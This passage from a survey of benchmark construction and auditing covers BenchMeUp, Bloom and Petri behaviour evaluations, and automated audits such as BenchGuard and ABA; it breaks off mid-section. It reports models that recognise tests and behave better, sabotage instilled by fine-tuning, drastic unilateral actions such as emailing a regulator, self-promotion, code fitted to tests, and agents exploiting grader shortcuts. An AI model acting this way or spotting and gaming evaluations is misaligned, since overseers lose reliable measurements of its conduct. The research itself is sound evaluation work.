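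Of the 198 instances eventually built, 108 failed replay at least once, with 170 failures in total. The most common cause, in 82 cases, was a build that relied on something left over in the agent's container. In another 47, a test script did not work in the new environment. These figures suggest how often validation in a clean container, which FACET also uses, is needed.

### The same requests given to Codex

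To test whether this structure is necessary, Bouzenia and Pradel gave the four requests to Codex, running on the same DeepSeek model that built BenchMeUp's instances. They asked for only five instances per session because Codex stopped early or ran out of context when they asked for more. The sessions produced 200 instances at about 7 cents each.

Scripts then checked every instance from both systems against seven criteria in order. Each row of the table counts the instances that met that row's criterion and all the criteria above it.

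| Criterion | BenchMeUp | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 198 | 200 |
| Comes from a real source | 197 | 194 |
| Satisfies the conditions in the request | 188 | 161 |
| Is not a duplicate | 188 | 121 |
| Has all the required files | 188 | 91 |
| Has an environment that builds | 188 | 30 |
| Has commands that run | 186 | 14 |
| Gives the expected outcome | 180 | 10 |

Codex lost the most instances at the build step, where 61 of the remaining 91 failed. Duplicates were the next largest problem. Codex tended to choose projects from memory instead of searching, and its sessions ran separately, so they often chose the same ones. In compiler autotuning, duplication eliminated 32 of 46 instances. Codex also cost more than BenchMeUp, at $1.40 in fees for each instance that met all the criteria, and a user would still have to find the ten good instances among the 200.

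The comparison is not entirely even, because BenchMeUp used Opus for searching and planning. Better searching can explain only part of the gap. Of the 121 suitable instances Codex selected, 10 (8%) met the remaining criteria, compared with 180 of 188 (96%) for BenchMeUp. Both used the same model for building, but BenchMeUp's builders also had a plan written by Opus and received error reports from replay. Bouzenia and Pradel report no run that separates these two advantages. Giving Codex only the plan or only the replay would show which matters more.

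*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* makes a more even comparison, although it concerns question sets instead of executable tasks. Four models each built three benchmarks, once as a single agent and once within a multi-agent pipeline, and two judge models scored the results out of 100. With the pipeline, the average score for testing the requested ability rose from 78.2 to 92.1, and the score for valid answers rose from 91.2 to 95.8. In a separate test with GPT-6.1 Sol, removing the step that divides the request into sub-tasks lowered the score for testing the requested ability from 99.6 to 83.9. Interpreting the request in writing seems to help even when the model stays the same. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the judges, so these scores could be somewhat generous. The gains are much smaller than BenchMeUp's, probably because a question has no software environment that can fail to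 build.

### What replay misses

Replay runs checks that an agent wrote, so it cannot show that they are the right checks. Of the 18 BenchMeUp instances that failed a criterion, 11 were for issue reproduction. Six of these 11 did not meet the conditions in the request, mostly because the project had fewer than 20 merged pull requests. The request stated that minimum explicitly, so agents do not always apply a written threshold. In another four, the issue's test did not go from failing to passing, even though the instance had passed replay.

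Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 instances by hand. For each task, they chose five that the best tool had solved and five it had not. They judged 37 of the 40 valid. The three invalid ones were all among the ten issue-reproduction instances, a sample too small to give a useful error rate for that task.

In two of the three, the construction agent wrote its own description of the problem instead of copying the GitHub issue. Such a description can reveal parts of the fix, as can the model-written instructions in SWE-rebench. In the third, the test checked a helper function unrelated to the issue.

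Six of the 40 instances had a defect in the joint command that decides whether a submission is correct. For example, a patch can mark the exposing test as skipped. No test then fails, so the joint command accepts the patch, which makes the task trivial to solve. The basic `run_tests` command avoids this error because it reports that no test ran. Replay did not reveal the flaw because it used only the developer's repair and an empty patch.

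Weak tests are a problem in handmade benchmarks too. In *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, Krafczyk and Schmid (2026) examined the 835 bugs in Defects4J and first excluded 180 that behaved too inconsistently for testing repair tools. Most of these had tests that gave different results when run alone than with the rest of the suite. Another 23 bugs had results that varied between runs, and one of them needed 13 runs before the variation appeared. A pipeline that replays an instance only a few times would probably miss such cases.

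For the remaining 655 bugs, Krafczyk and Schmid deleted one statement at a time from the faulty program and ran the tests. For 69 bugs, a single deletion made every test pass, although for 59 of them the developer's fix did more than delete code. One of these bugs is in Commons CLI, a library that prints help text for command-line programs. The library mishandled options whose argument had an empty name, and the developer fixed this by making a condition stricter. But deleting the code that prints argument names also makes every test pass, because no test checks that ordinary names still appear.

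That bug would satisfy all three conditions in BenchMeUp's plan, because the test fails before the fix, passes after it and fails again when the fix is removed. Submitting a few such deletions during replay would add a check with little extra work, since the pipeline already has scripts that apply a patch and run the tests.

### Instances that stop working

Bouzenia and Pradel wrote all four requests themselves, and they note that their knowledge of the system may have made those requests easier for it to process. They also note that all the material came from GitHub, so it is unclear how well the agents would search an app store or another company's issue tracker.

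Finished instances can also stop working. The seven packaged instances that existing tools could not use had faults such as build files that were no longer online and incompatible versions of pip, Python's package installer. Some of these instances had worked when BenchMeUp built them.

A container does not prevent this if the benchmark stores only the Dockerfile, the recipe for building the container, because each build downloads many of the parts again. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reran 5,298 Dockerfiles from GitHub projects less than two years after they had built successfully in 2023. Only 3,836 (72%) still built. Even a successful build may produce a different environment. In half of the cases where they could compare the old and new builds, at least 22.6% of the software packages had changed version. If a benchmark lost tasks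 at the rate these builds failed, scores from different years would not be comparable.

Bouzenia and Pradel suggest saving the finished container image, which already includes the downloaded software. But images also disappear. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of the original images had been stored but could retrieve only 1,541, so a benchmark's maintainers would need to keep copies in an archive they control.

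### A component responsible for each requirement

*Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair* (Ebrahim, September 2026) proposes a stricter way to make a benchmark follow its specification. The researcher fills in a configuration file instead of writing prose, and one or more components are responsible for each kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Example | Responsible component |
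|---|---|---|
| Program context | Python 3.11, a function that accumulates values | Prompt builder and corpus manager |
| Type of fault | Wrong logical operator | Prompt builder and validator |
| Difficulty | Easy | Prompt builder and validator |
| Quality | At least five tests | Validator |
| Definition of a correct repair | All tests pass | Validator |
| Mix of tasks | A quota for each type of fault | Scheduler and corpus manager |

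In this design, a language model invents the bugs. For the example in the table, it writes a function that accepts a score above a minimum *and* below a maximum, a faulty version with *or* in place of *and*, and a set of tests. A separate program, the validator, applies fixed rules to determine whether to admit the task. One of its checks makes small changes to the correct code and measures how many of them the tests detect (the mutation score). This check targets weak tests like those in Commons CLI, but it would catch that particular weakness only if the changes included deletions.

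Ebrahim's implementation, BenchCraft, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill 102 of 108 planned slots. The average mutation score was 95%. According to the validator, all 102 tasks had the requested type of fault, but tasks had to pass this check to be included.

BenchMeUp has no fixed component that counts merged pull requests, so projects with fewer than 20 could get through. Bouzenia and Pradel's evaluation scripts caught them afterward, and the pipeline could run the same check before accepting a candidate. A fixed rule for whether a commit fixes a real bug or whether a test matches an issue would be much harder to write. BenchCraft avoids such questions by limiting itself to invented bugs in single Python functions. Ebrahim acknowledges that these may not resemble real defects, and that nobody has yet tested whether the "difficult" tasks are harder for repair tools. The same model also writes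 the function and its tests, so both could contain the same misunderstanding.

Ebrahim also suggests that researchers share the specification instead of the tasks. Anyone could then generate a new set with a different random seed. Scores from two such sets are comparable only if the sets are equally difficult. BenchCraft's trial generated three sets with different seeds, and running the same repair tools on all three would be a simple way to compare their difficulty.

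## Behaviour tests generated from a description: Bloom

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures a behavior, such as flattering people, from a written description of it. One model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behavior and acts them out with the model under test, called the target. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Unlike a bug fix, flattery cannot be checked with a test suite. The scenarios have no correct output, so there is no reference solution to run and the usual acceptance rule cannot apply.

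Bloom has a companion tool, Petri, in which researchers write the scenarios themselves and look for any kind of misconduct. In 2026 Anthropic integrated the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The current version of Bloom, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, uses Petri to run its conversations.

### From description to score

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published benchmarks of four behaviors on 16 models. One is delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. They gave Bloom a definition and two real examples of sycophancy about health.

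In the understanding stage, a model reads this material and explains what the behavior is, how it appears, why it matters and which parts of each example show it. The ideation stage turns that text into scenarios. In the rollout stage, a model called the auditor plays the user and, if the scenario includes tools, makes up their output. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and another model summarizes the whole set.

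The table gives an invented example of the intermediate text in the current version. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a user claims telepathic contact with a pet.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | The model validates a user's delusion instead of bringing the conversation back to reality |
| Understanding | Validation can build up over several turns, and an isolated user may come to depend on it |
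| Scenario | A cat owner believes the cat sends them thoughts, and wants to cancel a visit to the vet because the cat objects |
| Target's system prompt | You help pet owners with everyday questions |
| Outline of the conversation | The user mentions the messages in passing, then asks for help interpreting them |
| Scoring rubric | 1–2: the model kindly explains that cats cannot send thoughts. 8–10: it treats the messages as real and helps interpret them |

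The conversation lasts up to five turns. If the target ends up offering advice on hearing the cat more clearly, the judge might give it a 9. With *sᵢ* as the score of transcript *i* and *N* transcripts in the set, Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7:

$$
E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge 7]
$$

Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations per model. Anthropic reports delusional sycophancy rates of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

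Every later stage receives the understanding text, which helps keep the stages consistent but also spreads any mistake in the text. For example, if the text defined validation to include sympathy for a distressed user, the scenarios would invite sympathy and the judge would penalize sympathetic replies. In the current version, each stage writes plain text files, so a researcher can correct the understanding text or delete a poor scenario before testing any model.

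In the original version of Bloom, a configuration file called the seed records the description, the examples, the model for each stage and settings such as the number of turns. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed with every result. In the current version, the behavior file holds the description, the number of scenarios and any extra instructions, but the user chooses the models and the turn limit when starting a run, so the file alone no longer specifies all of a run's settings.

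### Judges compared with people

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. The choice of judge matters, but the comparison favored the Claude models because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt by studying those models' mistakes.

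With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The result supports using Opus as a general judge, but each of the 12 behaviors has only three or four transcripts, too few to show much about its accuracy on any particular one. A researcher with a new description would need to label some transcripts of that behavior to check how well Opus judges it.

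Petrova and Burden (2026) ran a larger check on a similar judge in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They built a benchmark of 904 scenarios using Bloom's first two stages, Petri and handwritten cases, and wrote their own judging prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Five people rated each of 50 transcripts, including 30 chosen because the judge had scored them as borderline. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the average human scores was 0.75. But the judge and the human raters rarely marked the same specific faults (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the judge's scores are more trustworthy than the faults it marks to explain them.

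Even an accurate judge can mislead when the behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts show the behavior, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the others. About 20 of its 30 flags are then false. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. The judge flagged some transcripts for sabotage of safety research, but every flagged transcript that the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

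### Models with a known quirk

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters people across all possible conversations, so there is no true rate to compare with Bloom's. Gupta and colleagues instead altered models to behave in known ways. For each of ten quirks, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 or 3.7 a system prompt that told it to show the quirk, and hid that prompt from the auditor and the judge. They then ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Bloom separated the two models on nine quirks. These are some of the elicitation rates, read from Anthropic's chart:

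| Quirk | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the dignity of inanimate objects | About 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | About 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only fits the test cases | About 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with example transcripts) | About 65% | About 57% |

The test shows that scores rise when a strong form of the behavior is present, but not that the rates are right. Bloom found deference in fewer than half of the conversations with the model instructed to defer to users, so either the model often ignored its instruction or Bloom often missed the behavior. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because Bloom's description was the same text used to instruct the altered model. A researcher looking for an unknown fault in a new model has no such matching description.

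Bloom failed to distinguish the models on self-promotion. After reading the transcripts, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model promotes itself as much as the other version. Bloom's summary of that run suggests another explanation, because it describes the ordinary model as self-promotional "when explicitly prompted". If the scenarios asked the model to compare itself with human experts, they could have elicited self-promotion from both versions.

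*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides a test in which models were trained to show a behavior instead of being instructed to. It fine-tuned models on stories in which a character sabotages someone's work. Bloom then generated 12 scenarios, quite unlike the stories, in which a rude user asks medical or coding questions. Severe sabotage appeared in 9.1% of conversations after training on 100 sabotage stories and in 27.5% after training on 2,000. It stayed close to zero in the original model and in models trained without sabotage stories. This is better evidence that Bloom can detect a behavior in an unfamiliar setting without raising many false alarms.

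### Too little temptation, or too much

In a coding benchmark, contradictory parts usually make a task unfair, and an unintended shortcut makes it too easy. A behavior test has related problems, but its score can be either too high or too low.

If a scenario never gives the target a reason to misbehave, the target gets a good score for doing nothing. The auditor can cause this even when the scenario is sound. Gupta and colleagues tested one of the ten quirks, a tone that grows steadily more peppy, by running the same scenarios with different auditors. The average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10 with most auditors, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A low score with GPT-5 as auditor would therefore have reflected the auditor more than the target.

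An auditor's instructions can also distort harmless tasks. When Souly and colleagues told an auditor to look for misalignment, it sometimes rewrote such tasks. It turned one about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework instead of explaining it, which some targets then refused. They removed the instruction for the harmless tasks.

Bloom's auditor may also stop as soon as it thinks the behavior has appeared, as it did in 45% of 25-turn runs on self-preference. The rate then describes whole conversations with someone who is trying to provoke the behavior. If the chance of it appearing were 5% in each turn, independently, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

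$$
1-(1-0.05)^n
$$

which is 23% for five turns and 54% for 15. Real conversations are less simple. In some of the self-preference tests, longer conversations lowered the rate because the target had time to take back a biased choice.

Bloom's sabotage benchmark applies pressure intentionally. The system prompt tells the target to pursue a hidden malicious goal, so the score reflects the target's ability and willingness to follow that instruction. It does not measure how often the model commits sabotage unprompted.

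Builders can screen for leading scenarios before a run. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a generator of emotional-support scenarios that uses two judge models to reject any that steer the target toward particular advice. Bloom's judge can also rate how much effort the auditor needed, which helps researchers find conversations where the auditor pushed too hard.

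### Scenarios that look like tests

New scenarios prevent a model from recalling the questions, but it may still recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmarks, only Grok 4 and three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) repeatedly said that they suspected a test. The three Claude models also scored at or near zero on sycophancy and sabotage. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether they usually behave this well or did so because they noticed the test.

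People generally find generated scenarios believable, although models may not. Petrova and Burden's raters gave 100 scenarios an average of 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a separate generator of agent scenarios, two reviewers passed 95.9% on a combined check of realism, labeling and tool design.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measure the realism win rate. A judge model is given one test transcript and one real transcript and must pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it cannot tell them apart. Most of the published figures are for Petri, but they are relevant to Bloom because its current version uses Petri's auditor.

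On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, Petri's win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. The cheating rate of the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly. In this case the artificial details apparently did not distort the result much, though a model that changes its behavior only when it is almost certain the situation is real could produce the same finding.

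In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted four versions of each action and revised them using criticism from a copy of the target. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The revised conversations also drifted from their assigned scenarios, most of all with GPT-5.5.

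More realistic scenarios also changed which faults appeared. Much of GPT-5.5's original misconduct score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and its score fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests when they were hidden in routine work, though it had refused them when the auditor stated them openly.

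Some scenarios look suspicious whatever the details. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool output, from suspicion caused by the task. Kissane and colleagues measured a win rate near 0%, even with real resources, in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Their judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when users made harmful requests. A model may be just as suspicious of such requests in actual use, and if so, the test still represents its behavior there.

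That also complicates the measurement, because a judge can guess that the transcript with misconduct is the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by including misbehavior in 10 of its 30 real comparison transcripts. In its tests, an auditor continues real sessions, and the paper compares win rates before and after the continuation.

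### What filtering achieved

A realism filter can work during the conversation or after it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. With the classifier, Claude models said they suspected a test less often, by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenarios by hand reduced the rate by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so doing both would lower a rate of 30% to about 16%. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. On coding scenarios with GPT-5.5, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the filter left the realism win rate at 1% or less. The filter is off by default in the current version of Bloom.

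As a side effect, the changes in Petri 2.0 made opportunities for misconduct appear later and less conspicuously, and some targets missed them. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but part of that improvement came from not noticing the opportunity.

Gupta and colleagues filtered finished transcripts instead. From 150 conversations testing Sonnet 4.5 for self-preference, they removed those that the judge had rated 7 or higher for being unrealistic, invalid as a test or showing awareness of the test. The elicitation rate rose slightly. But filtering by awareness can bias a comparison between models, because it depends on the target's output. The filter removes more conversations for a model whose output mentions suspicion of a test than for one whose output doesn't, so the two are scored on different scenarios. Reporting the rate with and without the filter would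 show how much this matters.

### Comparing runs with different scenarios

Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, and the auditor adapts to each reply. Gupta and colleagues found that elicitation rates usually varied little between repeated runs with the same configuration. But if a model's true rate is 50%, the rate measured from 100 independent conversations has a standard error of 5 points. The gap between two such models tested on separate sets has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The uncertainty is larger when many scenarios are variants of a few basic ideas, and at a diversity setting of 0.2, 50 scenarios come from only ten.

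As on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, giving both models the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about the gap. With *Ê*<sub>A</sub> and *Ê*<sub>B</sub> as the two measured rates,

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat E_A-\hat E_B)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat E_A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat E_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat E_A,\hat E_B)
$$

If some scenarios are more tempting than others for both models, the covariance is positive and the error shrinks. In the current version, a researcher generates the scenarios once and leaves the files in place for every model. The conversations still diverge after the first reply. Only Bloom's static mode, which uses single fixed questions, gives every model the same prompts.

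Changing the configuration can change what the test measures. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. A difference in bias scores between two such sets of questions could come entirely from the questions.

Rankings are more stable than rates, but they also change with the settings. With examples modeled on Anthropic's earlier test of self-preference, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as that test. Gupta and colleagues then measured how well the rankings agreed across settings, using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they don't agree. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for the auditor's reasoning effort. With four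 models, 0.38 is compatible with chance (p = 0.21). Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, so its place in the ranking is fairly robust, but the order of the other three models is not.

| Claim | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes shows the behavior | The description, with people reading the transcripts that count as evidence |
| Model A shows it more often than model B | Also the scenarios, auditor, judge, turn limit and score threshold |
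| A new version shows it less often than the old one | All of these, including the exact versions of the auditor and judge |

The last comparison becomes difficult when a company withdraws the model that served as auditor or judge. The researcher then has to run the old target again with the replacement, if the old target is still available. Keeping published scenarios fixed for years is also risky. Gupta and colleagues warn that models trained on them could become better at recognizing Bloom's tests. To avoid that, the researcher can generate a new set of scenarios and run both versions of the target on it.

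## Automated audits of finished benchmarks

OpenAI had five or more engineers review each suspect task in its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Few benchmarks are reviewed this closely after release. Since 2025, researchers have tried less labor-intensive ways to find bad tasks, first with a checklist and then with language models that read the tasks. These newer audits cover hundreds of benchmarks, some written by people and some generated.

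### A checklist for agent benchmarks

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues turned their distinction between task validity and outcome validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, then combined the known faults in such benchmarks with advice from software testing and their own experience of building them.

One part of the checklist covers task validity, such as whether the agent can access the answers and whether the environment is clean before each task. Another part covers outcome validity, and its checks depend on the grading method. For example, a verifier that searches a reply for the right phrase should not pass a reply that lists every possible answer. The rest covers reporting, such as whether the builders disclose known flaws.

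Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of them, τ-bench, tests agents in customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so on these tasks the verifier passes any attempt that changes nothing. An agent that gave only empty replies therefore scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

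The acceptance rule from the first section would have rejected these tasks, because their verifier passes the initial state. But it would also have removed every task where the agent should refuse. A better fix would be to check that the agent told the customer why the change was impossible.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
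| WebArena (using websites) | A judge model accepts empty replies when the expected answer is "N/A", and text matching ignores irrelevant additions | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach the benchmark's own tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
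| OSWorld (desktop use), browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

These figures measure different things. The 38% and 100% are scores an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and an honest agent might gain much less. The KernelBench figure comes from code that an earlier project had actually produced. For OSWorld, 28 points is the entire share of broken tasks, which implies that the agent would have passed all of them if the websites had not changed.

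Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. One check searched a log for a sign of an attack without confirming that the attack had worked, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents in trial runs also kept passing the same kind of attack, which revealed another fault. Correcting it lowered success rates by 10 points.

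### Comparing the parts of each task

An expert still has to apply a checklist. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave much of that work to language models. Their tool BenchGuard, released in April 2026, puts a task's instruction, reference solution, verifier and environment settings into one prompt.

The model first works out what the instruction requires. It then checks whether the reference solution does that, whether the verifier measures it, whether the instruction leaves out anything essential, and whether the environment has the necessary files and software. Finally, it merges or splits its findings so that each corresponds to one repair. A program also runs fixed checks that need no model.

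Each finding cites the relevant lines and includes a severity level and the model's confidence that the fault is real. BenchGuard discards findings with a confidence below 0.3 and passes the rest to experts. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence values are not calibrated, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such findings are correct.

The first benchmark audited was ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 faults that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instruction required a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which are text codes for chemical structures, but the verifier checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

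Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 10 of the 12 faults, and five models together found 11. However, the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits, so these figures are a poor measure of how many faults the models missed.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a more independent test. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, making 24 corrections. BenchGuard audited the original versions of the tasks, and a judge model compared its findings with the experts' corrections.

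| Auditor | Corrections matched exactly | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 24 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 of 24 | 383 | $14.38 |

Of the 383 findings, 272 did not even partly match any expert correction. Tu and colleagues reviewed these in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of real inconsistencies. Several models had reported the same inconsistencies, so the 24 findings covered five distinct problems. The other 248, about 65% of all findings, included minor clarifications, warnings about scoring and places where a scientist could reasonably have chosen another method. Some may be useful, but most would give a maintainer little to fix.

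The experts' corrections are also an imperfect standard. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction did not mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not corrected it. In another, the experts added a request for a decimal instead of a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

### An agent that audits 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), starts from a benchmark's name and web address. One agent downloads the material and writes a script that puts every task into a common format. Another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, opens each task's files and looks for faults in the instruction, environment and verifier.

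The auditor is told to imagine five competent developers who get the task's instruction but not its tests. If most of them would fail the tests, the task has a fault. The fault is major if expertise could not make up for the missing or misleading information, and minor if a developer could work out what the task requires with effort. A task that is clear but very hard has no fault.

Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks that at least two of five recent model announcements had cited, and added others from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They left out benchmarks with subjective grading. They audited 34,285 tasks in total, using a sample of typically 200 tasks from most of the large benchmarks. The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

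| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

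The most common type of fault depended on how a field grades its tasks. In mathematics and science, where a program usually compares the reply with a fixed answer, unclear instructions caused 65% and 69% of the faults. In safety and retrieval, where many tasks use judge models or scoring rubrics, grading problems caused 51% and 57%. Environment faults were nearly absent from question sets and more common in benchmarks with complex software.

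A few benchmarks strongly affect some of these rates. In four safety benchmarks, the auditor found major faults in at least 88% of tasks, including 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. Without those four, the rate for safety would be about a third. When the auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the tasks may share a single fault, or the auditor may have misunderstood the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues do not compare handwritten tasks with generated ones, but their counts include both.

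| Benchmark | How the tasks were made | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Written by scientists | 5 of 198 (3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Written by academic experts | 137 of 500 (27%) |
| GDPval | Written by professionals | 80 of 220 (36%) |
| Reasoning Gym | Generated by fixed programs | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| KGQAGen | Generated by a model from a database of facts | 11 of 100 (11%) |
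| NaturalReasoning | Generated by a model from web text | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Taken from code history, then reviewed by people | 21 of 500 (4%) |
| SWE-bench-Live | Taken from code history by an automated pipeline | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The range is wide for both kinds, so how the tasks were written does not predict quality on its own. The last two rows suggest that human review helps, which fits the earlier finding that reviewers removed two-thirds of SWE-bench's tasks. But the two benchmarks also draw on different projects, which may explain some of the difference.

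### How accurate the flags are

Wang and colleagues checked ABA against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. They extracted 21 separate faults from the repairs. ABA, running on Opus 4.6, found 14 of them and partly identified three more. It also reported faults in 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. The researchers reviewed 11 findings from seven of these tasks and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

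They also reviewed 56 of the major faults that ABA reported in 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% applied everywhere, roughly 19% of all audited tasks would have a major fault of the kind reported, instead of 25.7%. But none of the 12 benchmarks came from medicine or safety, the fields with the highest rates.

ABA also misses faults. In the main audit, it read the tasks without seeing any attempts at them. Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on eight benchmarks with records of agents' attempts, which can reveal problems such as a missing program or a test that rejects working code. The main audit had found only about half of the major faults that the repeat audit found. The count for SWE-bench Verified looks low for the same reason. ABA found 21 major faults there, while OpenAI's audit found at least 82 flawed tasks. ABA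 did flag both of the examples that OpenAI published, the pylint and SymPy tasks.

All of these reviews started from flagged tasks or known repairs. A human review of a random sample of tasks that ABA rated clean would show more directly how many faults ABA misses.

An ABA audit costs about $0.60 per task, so the whole study would have cost around $20,000. With the same model, ABA found 15 of the 24 BixBench corrections and BenchGuard found 13, but BenchGuard cost only about $0.12 per task. Running BenchGuard with all five models found 20 and cost about $0.29 per task. For a benchmark made of text and short programs, asking several models once each may be a better use of money than having one agent explore the files, although people must then read more findings.

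### Passing without the intended skill

ABA's rubric covers tests that accept wrong work, but an agent can also pass in ways unrelated to the task's wording. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines protocol validity as the requirement that an agent use the intended skill to earn its score. This is close to task validity, but it covers everything the agent can see or change during a run.

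In a July 2026 study, Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 records of runs from 15 agent benchmarks. A judge model, usually GPT-5.5, looked for a shortcut within the agent's reach, evidence that the agent used it, and evidence that the grader gave credit for the result. Fixed checks then confirmed that the files and log entries the judge cited existed. They sort the weaknesses into five classes. The last column shows the number of tasks affected in AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering problems.

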